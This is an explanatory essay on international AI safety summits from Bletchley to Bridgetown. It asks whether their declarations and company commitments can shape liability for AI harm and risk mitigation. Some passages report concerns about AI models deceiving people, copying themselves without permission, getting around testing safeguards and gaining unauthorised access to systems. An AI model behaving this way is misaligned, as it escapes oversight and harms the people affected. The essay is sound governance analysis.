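# Whether international AI safety summits can shape liability for AI harm and the mitigation of AI risk

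## What the summits are, and what liability and mitigation mean

International AI safety summits are meetings at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the dangers of advanced AI and agree on joint texts. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Geneva is next, in June 2027. No summit has produced a treaty. Governments have endorsed political declarations, which create no treaty obligations, and companies have made voluntary promises. It is an open question whether such texts can change who pays when AI does damage, and whether they make that damage less likely.

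### From Bletchley to Geneva

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a briefing paper from just before the first summit, gives ministers' reasons for holding it. They thought that AI models were improving quickly, that their abilities were hard to predict even for their builders, and that by default a wide range of people could get hold of them, including some with hostile intentions. The paper concentrates on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and on two kinds of risk. These are misuse, such as a model helping someone prepare a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system no longer acts as the people responsible for it intend. Ministers left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international forums and to domestic policy.

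The UK's published objectives for the summit it hosted were a shared understanding of the risks, a continuing process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations to take, joint research (including on how to test models), and a demonstration that safe development would let people use AI for good. None of the five covered compensation for people harmed by AI. The UK government also welcomed voluntary measures as steps organisations could take quickly and "on an interim basis" while understanding of the technology improved.

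The countries present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists among the tangible results the launch of British and American AI safety institutes and a promise by seven leading AI companies to let the British institute test their next models before release. Later summits produced much the same mix of joint statements, company promises and technical bodies, though the emphasis changed.

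| Date | Place and host | Stated theme | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, UK | Safety | Bletchley Declaration |
| May 2024 | Seoul, South Korea (with the UK) | Safety, innovation, inclusion | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made by companies |
| February 2025 | Paris, France (with India) | Action | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| February 2026 | New Delhi, India | Impact | Delhi Declaration |
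| June 2027 | Geneva, Switzerland | – | – |
| *Outside the series:* | | | |
| September 2026 | UN high-level week; Norway and Finland | Control of frontier AI | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models |
| November 2026 | Paris, France | Safety and security | 2026 Paris Declaration |
| November 2026 | Bridgetown; Barbados and the UN | Safety | Bridgetown Call to Action |

As the hosts changed, the summits' themes moved from "safety" to "action" and then to the spread and use of AI, according to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) from Brookings, another Washington think tank. The paper calls the New Delhi meeting "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". India opened its summit to 300,000 people, whereas the UK had planned for around 100. The next summit is set for 21 and 22 June 2027, as Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*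 (2026) reported in July.

National leaders took up AI safety again in the autumn of 2026, though outside the summit series. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published a short appeal for testing, common standards and a possible international institution. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries the first signatures, from leaders of 20 states and the European Commission. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that the number of states had risen to 32 by 20 November. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported in the week of the appeal that the heads of large AI companies had made a similar plea, asking the United Nations to set controls on the technology they were building.

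Then, in Paris on 9 November, nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a declaration. In one clause, the governments mention legal responsibility for large-scale damage. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists these first signatories. Two weeks later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Bridgetown summit by video that 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Bridgetown summit ended with its own call to action, which urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

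Some of the names are easy to confuse. The Paris Declaration of November 2026, which France also calls the Paris Call, is a different text from the statement of the February 2025 Paris summit. The Geneva summit of 2027 is not a sequel to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought UN member states to Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

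### The report and the network

Declarations change with each host, but two products of the series have lasted. The first is the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them. The countries at Bletchley asked for it. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated someone to its advisory panel. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), over 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. The first full edition came out in January 2025, as the law firm Wiggin notes in *International AI Safety Report published*, and the second on 3 February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The report makes no specific policy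 recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* stresses. It leaves governments, and in principle courts, to decide what follows from the evidence.

The second is a network of government bodies that test AI models or study how to test them. It grew out of a statement of intent at the Seoul summit. Institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Their mission statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes them as technical organisations. They work mainly on how to measure what a model can do and how to get comparable results in different countries.

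In December 2025, after about a year, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported. The British institute had already become the AI Security Institute, and the US had renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's new name to a new focus that suits its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, with the UK as coordinator. The name is weak evidence that the work has changed. The members have since met in Seoul and issued a document on best practice in evaluation, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation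 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presents as a continuation of their earlier work.

### Liability

Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. If no rule places this duty on anyone, the injured person or their insurer bears the loss.

Suppose a woman leaves her electric bicycle charging overnight in the hallway of a block of flats. The battery catches fire and burns out the flat next door, and her neighbour wants to know who will pay for the damage.

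Under the law of negligence, a person or firm is liable for the fire if their carelessness caused it. The neighbour has to show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, breached it, and thereby caused the damage. For example, the cyclist may have used a cheap charger against the manual's advice, or the manufacturer may have skipped a test that would have revealed a faulty cell. The level of care the law requires is called the standard of care, and a court sets it by considering what a reasonable person or firm would have done in the circumstances. Common industry practice counts as evidence, although a court can find a whole industry careless. If both the cyclist and the manufacturer took reasonable care, the claim fails, regardless of how much damage the fire did.

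Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. If a parliament made battery manufacturers strictly liable for fires, the neighbour would need to prove only that the battery started the fire and what the fire destroyed. Even a manufacturer with a perfect testing record would have to pay. Legal systems tend to reserve strict liability for activities that are dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with explosives.

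Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. In many countries, including those of the European Union, it falls between the other two kinds of liability, because the neighbour need not prove that the manufacturer was careless but must prove that the battery was defective. Roughly, this means it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. A single bad cell would count as a defect, as would a design that overheats in every unit or a missing warning about chargers. If the battery was sound until the cyclist drove a nail through it, the manufacturer would owe nothing.

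All of this gets harder when an AI system does the damage. The industry is young and has few settled practices, lawyers disagree about when software is a product, and the developer of a model, the firm that built an application on it and the person who typed the instruction may each blame the others. allAfrica reports that at the Bridgetown summit somebody asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents (a model that acts on its own through other computers) hacked a bank in her country, and she said yes. That answer is about what ought to happen, but to collect any money, the bank would need a rule of negligence, strict liability or product liability that fits the case, and a court able to apply it to a company that is probably abroad.

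A firm can therefore be morally responsible for harm but owe nothing in law, or owe large damages without having done anything blameworthy, as a careful manufacturer can under strict liability.

Fines are different again, because a company pays them to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. The neighbour with the burnt flat normally receives none of the money. A director of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, told an event around the Bletchley summit that many uses of AI already fell under the UK's Online Safety Act. CSIS records that she pointed to fines set as a share of worldwide turnover, powers to disrupt a service, and "senior management liability". Here "liability" means that managers risk punishment, not that anyone must compensate a victim. The word "accountability" in summit texts can be just as ambiguous.

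### Mitigation, before and after the harm

Mitigation means measures that make harm from AI less likely or less severe. (Lawyers also use the word for something different, an injured person's duty to limit their losses.) For example, a cut-off that stops a hot battery from charging makes a fire less likely, and a fire door makes it less severe. For an AI model, the equivalents include tests before release, limits on who may use a dangerous capability, monitoring, and a reliable way to switch the model off. In 2023 the UK government noted that "AI safety" had no universally agreed meaning and defined it similarly, as the prevention and mitigation of physical, psychological or economic harms, whether deliberate or accidental.

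Regulation is the obvious legal tool for mitigation because it applies before harm occurs. An authority can require battery manufacturers to run certain tests and punish those who skip them, even if nothing has burned. Liability applies after a fire, when someone makes a claim, but it can also prevent harm because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. Economists call this deterrence. In a made-up example, a manufacturer sells 100,000 batteries, three of which will cause fires that each cost the neighbours €150,000. An extra test would cost €2 per battery, or €200,000 in all, and prevent two of the fires, or €300,000 of damage. If the manufacturer has to pay for the fires, testing leaves it €100,000 better off. If the neighbours bear their own losses, testing costs the manufacturer €200,000 and brings it no benefit except perhaps a better reputation.

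Deterrence works poorly where victims cannot trace the harm to its source or where the company expects to win in court. Damage beyond what the company owns adds no deterrence, because nobody can collect it. This limit matters for AI because the summits began with a concern about very large harms. Regulation has a different weakness, since officials must know in advance which precautions to demand. The British briefing of 2023 said that even the builders of frontier models could not always foresee what their models would be able to do.

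### What a non-binding text could change

Lawyers call the products of the summits soft law, meaning written, agreed norms that no court can directly enforce. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described the risk management framework under discussion at Bridgetown in similar terms. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said, according to Global Issues. He said countries could use it to build their own arrangements.

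Soft law may still have force. Michael Frank, writing for CSIS, argues that norms can have the practical effect of law, drawing on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that norms regulate technology alongside law, markets and technical design. He cites the public anger at UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, after news that it had used algorithms to press staff into ending patients' cover. A class action was pending, but Frank expected the damage to the company's reputation to make others hesitate whatever the court decided. He offers no data on how other insurers behaved, so this remains a prediction. His example does separate two effects a summit text might have, which are to influence legal liability and to deter companies through concern for their reputation.

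A summit could alter legal liability, so that somebody who would have paid nothing now has to pay, or the reverse. It could also reduce risk directly, because companies or governments behave differently once they have signed an agreement. Either could happen without the other. A promise might lead to better testing and never come up in a lawsuit, while a new right to compensation might move money from insurers to victims without changing the number of accidents.

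There are five routes by which a text without binding force could have such effects:

1. Legislation. A parliament turns a summit promise into a statute, with fines for those who break it or a right to sue for those it protects.
2. Negligence. A court takes what companies promised as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Had the battery manufacturers jointly pledged to test every batch, the neighbour's lawyer would certainly bring the pledge to court.
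3. Product and consumer law. A claimant argues that a model without the promised safeguards was defective, or that the promise misled the people who bought it.
4. Treaties and the duties of states. Governments build a binding agreement on cross-border harm out of a declaration, or a declaration helps to show what care states already owe each other.
5. Direct changes in practice. Companies test more, report incidents or hold back a model, and governments pay for institutes that check their work, with no court or parliament involved.

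## What the summit texts promise

All five routes start from wording. A parliament can copy a precise promise into a statute, and a claimant's lawyer can read it out in court, but neither can do much with a shared aspiration. Three tests show how usable a promise is:

- Who undertakes it? Signatories may promise to act themselves, or only urge others to.
- Does it name a definite act, so that people could agree on whether someone had done it?
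- Could an outsider, with no access to the company or ministry concerned, tell that the signatory had broken it?

If the landlord of the block with the burnt flat promises the tenants a smoke alarm on each landing by 1 March, the promise passes all three tests, since any tenant can check for the alarms on 2 March. A letter saying only that fire safety is a shared responsibility would fail all three. But a promise can pass every test and still be trivial.

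### What governments undertook at Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including China and the United States. New Zealand joined in October 2024. In its most pointed passage, the declaration states that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe through testing and other measures. The developers did not sign it, and the governments only "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and mitigate harmful capabilities, in whatever way suits the context.

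In the declaration, the governments resolved to identify risks of shared concern and to build their own risk-based policies. They added that approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks, so a country with strict licensing and a country with no AI law could both comply. They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, but did not settle who would run it or when it would start. In the last sentence, they look forward to meeting again in 2024, which is the easiest part of the declaration to check.

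The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three government texts from the Seoul summit. On 21 May, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement on safety science. Ministers of 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement the next day. The ministers' list omits China, Brazil and Ireland, which were at Bletchley, and adds Mexico, which was not. In the declaration, leaders "note" the safety commitments that companies made at the same summit. Diplomats use that verb to acknowledge that something exists without committing to it themselves.

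The ministers went into more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. They said a model could create severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state groups trying to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also discussed the thresholds at which such risks become severe without mitigation.

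The ministers' statement is weaker than the British announcement of it suggests. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. In the statement itself, ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit in France. Outsiders can check whether proposals appeared by then, but a minister who arrived in Paris without any would not have broken a commitment, because the statement expresses only an ambition to develop them.

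### The Seoul commitments, step by step

The companies' own text from Seoul is much more exact. Sixteen companies made the original Frontier AI Safety Commitments, nine of them American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, reproduces the wording in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

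Suppose one of these companies is training a model that turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks.

The company must first assess the risk before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. It should also consider results from outside testers and its home government, again as appropriate.

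Next the company sets thresholds, which are levels of risk it would consider intolerable without adequate mitigation. It might write that none of its models may enable an unskilled person to shut down a regional power grid. It has to explain how it chose each threshold, give concrete examples, and monitor how close its models are to reaching it. Governments and other trusted parties should have a say, but each company decides, and companies don't have to choose the same thresholds.

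The company then explains how it will keep the risk below the threshold. It could train the model to refuse certain requests and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. If tests show that the model has reached the threshold anyway, the company must follow a procedure it has set out in advance, and continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.

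"In the extreme", when no safeguard is good enough, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strictest promise, and the only one in any of the summit texts to forgo a product.

Finally, the company publishes all this in a safety framework, which it promised to do by the summit in France. It also has to report publicly on how it carries out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. It should share the more sensitive details with trusted parties such as its home government. It must also explain how outsiders help check its risk assessments, "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

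The promise to publish a framework passes all three tests, because the companies are named, the document is definite and the deadline is public. The promise to set thresholds does nearly as well. Anyone can read a framework and check whether it sets thresholds. The companies also agreed, in a definition at the end of the text, that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they did not specify who should be able to assess this.

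The promise to hold back a dangerous model is also definite, but a breach would be hard to detect. Outsiders can see only that a company has released a model capable of hacking. If the company says its safeguards brought the risk back below the threshold, anyone who disagrees will need the test results and probably access to the model. Checking is even harder when a company develops and uses a model only internally.

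The companies can also change their thresholds, because they reserved the right to revise their approaches as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. A company that raised its threshold a week before a release and gave its reasons on its website would arguably have kept its commitment.

The second of three intended outcomes in the Seoul commitments is that organisations are "accountable" for developing and deploying their models safely. The text under that heading deals with internal governance: assigning roles, giving staff enough resources, and reviewing the arrangements. This makes a company accountable to itself, which is further from liability than the heading suggests.

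The companies also affirmed current good practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images. A customer could check the last practice fairly easily by generating an image and looking for a label.

### Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026

The first Paris summit drew participants from over 100 countries, according to the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025) reports that 58 countries and 15 institutions signed the statement. Signatories included China, India, the EU and the African Union Commission, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom did not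 sign, and the UK complained of a lack of "practical clarity" on global governance, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

The signatories called for AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. It is hard to imagine what would count as breaking such a general promise. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework* mentions two more tangible results: an observatory on AI's energy use, steered by the International Energy Agency, and a coalition of companies for sustainable AI. Anyone can check whether the observatory exists, but it covers electricity consumption rather than dangerous models.

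In New Delhi a year later, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration when it was adopted, and more joined afterwards. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) prints the text, which contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never "safety" or "risk". Under the heading of secure and trusted AI, the participants recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that enable innovation. Elsewhere they mostly "take note" of, but do not commit to using, things that others have made: a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses, and principles for retraining workers.

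The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). They had not both endorsed a declaration from a summit in the series since Bletchley. The text contained very little for either country to object to.

In New Delhi, leading frontier developers and Indian firms endorsed the Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which contain two promises. The first is to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems, so that researchers and officials can study the effects on jobs and productivity. An outsider could tell if a company published nothing, though a thin report might be enough to comply. The second is to strengthen the testing of models in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. To check whether a company had done this, an outsider would have to know how much testing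 it did before.

The multilingual promise is relevant to harm, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. But neither commitment covers the severe risks that the companies at Seoul had addressed. Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful. He saw the existence of any commitments as a good sign and wanted them to lead to binding international agreements.

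### The Call for Control

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which leaders published in September 2026, returned to the subject of Bletchley in blunter language. It said that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and insisted that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control. The text on the Finnish president's website contains three requests.

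Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

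These three ideas are more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but the leaders "call for" them without committing to carry them out, even where only governments can act. A company can promise to test its models, but testing becomes mandatory only when a legislature or regulator requires it. No signatory promised to pass such a law, so none would break a commitment if nothing came of the appeal.

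The first signatories came from Europe, Africa, Asia, Australia and Canada, and included Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Japan were not among them, although more states signed later.

### The 2026 Paris Declaration

Governments and companies signed the declaration of 9 November together, whereas at Seoul they had adopted separate texts. Reports of who signed differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, along with four supporting organisations from civil society, and notes that the list was still open. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, gives the same six and ten. The list that the Dutch government published on 10 November is later and has nine of each:

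- Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom are the additions. Sakana AI, a company on the Canadian list, is missing from the Dutch one. The wording also changed slightly. In the Canadian version, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification".

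The signatories made three groups of promises. The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. This includes publishing the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and creating a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results. There is no deadline, but outsiders would eventually notice if the repository were not created.

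The second group concerns responsibility. All the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation. The standards are those that the authorities have "established or recognized", so where an authority has done neither, a company has no standards to comply with.

Developers make more specific promises. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also support independent evaluation, provided it is proportionate to the risk and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outside evaluators access to its models for a few days before each release could fairly say that this is its existing practice.

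The developers' clearest promise is to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training or internal use. The promise covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes copies of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For those models, the developers only "acknowledge" the danger that people will remove the safeguards, and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of openness. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a shutdown mechanism works before it is needed.

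The third group covers information sharing and early warning. All the signatories are "committed" to these in the opening sentence, but the details are weaker. The signatories recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting serious incidents, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The governments make the firmest promise. They commit to offer confidential channels through which whistleblowers, including company employees, can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation, and an employee could check whether such a channel exists.

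Stanciuc reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. The Seoul commitments set no shared limits either, but they obliged each company to set its own and to stop if it could not stay within them. The 2026 Paris Declaration mentions the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not repeat the promise to stop.

### The clause on large-scale damages

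One of the promises on responsibility applies only to governments. In it, policy makers "recognize the need to ensure that legal frameworks clarify responsibilities and accountability" when AI causes "large-scale damages". Their stated aims are to protect the interests of those affected, "including where harm crosses borders", and to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development".

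No earlier text in this sequence goes as far. The Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul texts, the New Delhi Declaration and the Call for Control never use the words "liability" or "compensation", and press accounts of the February 2025 Paris statement mention nothing similar. The 2026 Paris Declaration doesn't use either word, although it plainly covers the same subject.

The nearest precedent is in the Seoul ministers' statement, where the ministers encourage everyone involved, including developers, to promote accountability by seeking to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts". A remedy can mean money for an injured person, but it can equally mean a software update, and this encouragement gives nobody a right to either. When the ministers listed the legal frameworks that governments should consider for AI innovation, they named personal data, copyright and other intellectual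 property.

The Paris clause is still a weak promise. Governments "recognize the need" for clearer law, but a few paragraphs later they "commit to offer" whistleblower channels, so the drafters evidently had a stronger verb available. The companies signed the whole declaration, but the clause does not oblige them to pay, buy insurance or accept a foreign court's authority.

The most important word in the Paris clause is "clarify". A statute making developers strictly liable for every large disaster would clarify their responsibilities. So would one that capped their payments at €10 million, one that put the whole burden on the firms using the model, or one that excused any developer whose model had passed an approved test. Governments could adopt any of these and cite the clause in support. Only leaving the law as unsettled as it is now would be hard to reconcile with it.

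The two purposes can also conflict. Suppose criminals shut down a hospital network with help from a model that a company has released, and the losses come to €400 million. Capping the company's liability at €10 million would give it certainty about the most it could owe, but leave the hospitals to bear €390 million. Strict liability with compulsory insurance would serve both purposes better, since the victims could collect and the company would know its premium in advance. Nothing in the clause indicates which approach the signatories prefer. Its wording suggests a compromise between governments that wanted to protect victims and others that wanted to reassure investors, but this is a guess.

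"Large-scale" has no definition either, in money, in lives or in the number of people affected. The clause presumably does not apply if a chatbot gives one patient a dangerous dose, but it might if the same error modestly injures 10,000 patients. ("Damages" in English law means the money that a court awards, but the signatories must mean the harm.) Because the clause covers only large-scale harm, it leaves out the kind of injury that people are most likely to bring to an ordinary court.

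The mention of borders is the more important new element. Frontier developers are concentrated in a few countries but have customers everywhere, so someone harmed by a model will often have to sue abroad. The governments accepted in writing that this problem exists and that domestic law should not ignore it, though they did not settle which country's courts or law should apply. Since November 2026, a legislator who wants a liability bill, or a diplomat who wants to open negotiations, has been able to quote a sentence to that effect that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed alongside the governments.

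### The Bridgetown Call to Action

More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, safety bodies, universities and civil society met in Bridgetown two weeks later, according to 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. They produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which is mainly about resources. It calls on governments, businesses, financial institutions and foundations to invest in the Global South, but gives no amount or date. Xinhua also reports that participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, to give each country a basic level of computing power.

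Computing power and trained staff matter for safety because a country without them cannot test the models its people use. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, also said the summit had heeded the September appeal, the Call for Control.

At the close, UN Secretary-General António Guterres separately made a more definite request, asking member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI risk management framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year. That deadline would make failure easy to see, but member states have not accepted it, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026.

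Two ideas that speakers raised in Bridgetown would go further than any of the texts. Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the 2026 Paris Declaration before they gain access to markets, allAfrica reports. The declaration is voluntary and contains no such condition. Mia Mottley, the host, agreed that a government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of the sale, whereas under the declaration the developer controls the switch.

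### Who signed and who stayed out

No major text since the Bletchley Declaration has matched both its breadth and its focus on dangerous capabilities. The table shows where five of the most important parties stood. It uses the first list for the Call for Control and the Dutch list of 10 November for the 2026 Paris Declaration.

| Text | US | China | UK | EU | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
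| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (host) |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | No | No | Yes (Commission) | No |
| 2026 Paris Declaration | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions in November 2026, but the United States did not sign, according to Stanciuc. The missing signature matters a good deal for the clause on large-scale damages, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies and their government has not joined the signatories in recognising a need for clearer law.

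Only five of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments are on the Dutch list of signatories to the second Paris text: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google and Meta made the Seoul commitments but did not sign the second Paris text in November 2026. Their Seoul promises still stand, including the one about holding back a model, but they have not promised the shutdown mechanisms.

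### The promises against the three tests

The strongest promises are to publish something or set something up. The promises most directly aimed at preventing a disaster, such as holding back a model or being able to switch it off, specify an action but are hard for outsiders to check. The texts are weakest on compensation for victims, because the only clause on it specifies no action.

| Promise | Who undertakes it | Definite act? | Could an outsider detect a breach? |
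|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: identify shared risks, build national policies | Governments | No | No |
| Seoul ministers: propose thresholds for severe risk before the French summit | Governments, as an "ambition" | Partly | Missing proposals would show, but would break no promise |
| Seoul commitments: assess risks before release | Companies | Yes | Only if the company publishes its assessments |
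| Seoul commitments: set thresholds of intolerable risk | Companies, each for itself | Yes | Yes if there are none; a crossed threshold may stay hidden |
| Seoul commitments: do not develop or deploy if risk stays above the threshold | Companies | Yes | Rarely, since the company judges the risk |
| Seoul commitments: publish a safety framework by the French summit | Companies | Yes | Yes |
| Paris 2025: observatory on AI's energy use | Signatories, through the International Energy Agency | Yes | Yes |
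| New Delhi Declaration: take note of voluntary tools and principles | Nobody | No | No |
| New Delhi commitments: publish data on use | Companies | Yes | Yes, unless the report is merely thin |
| New Delhi commitments: strengthen multilingual testing | Companies | Partly | Hardly |
| Call for Control: mandatory testing, shared incident reports, a possible institution | Nobody; leaders ask others to act | Partly | No promise to break |
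| 2026 Paris Declaration: publish evaluation results, create a repository | All signatories | Yes, without a date | Eventually |
| 2026 Paris Declaration: disclose capabilities and known risks | Developers | Yes | Silence would show; concealment would not |
| 2026 Paris Declaration: build shutdown mechanisms | Developers | Yes | Hardly, before an emergency |
| 2026 Paris Declaration: offer channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Yes | Yes |
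| 2026 Paris Declaration: clarify responsibility for large-scale damages | Governments "recognize the need" | No | No |
| Bridgetown Call to Action: invest in capacity in the Global South | Nobody; the summit urges others | No | No |

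## How voluntary commitments become legislation

Codification turns a practice or a promise into binding law. The obvious summit promise to codify is the one companies made in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework and act on it.

Wildeford argued for this route in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit of February 2025. A single company starts with an internal policy, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments then draw many companies into a shared promise, such as the Seoul commitments. The companies learn by trial how to keep the promise, and the methods that work become best practice. If too few companies follow these practices, or the practices prove too weak, legislators make them compulsory and can add to them. Wildeford compares this to aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through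 their industry associations before American regulators built formal rules on them.

For a summit to deserve credit for a law, four things have to be true:

1. The summit got companies to promise something they would not have done anyway.
2. The practice proved workable.
3. Legislators copied it.
4. The law added something the promise lacked, normally a penalty.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories at Seoul. Their experience shows that a company can write such a document and stay in business, which is much of what a cautious legislator wants to know. But this evidence of workability is easy to overrate, because it doesn't show whether the frameworks prevent harm.

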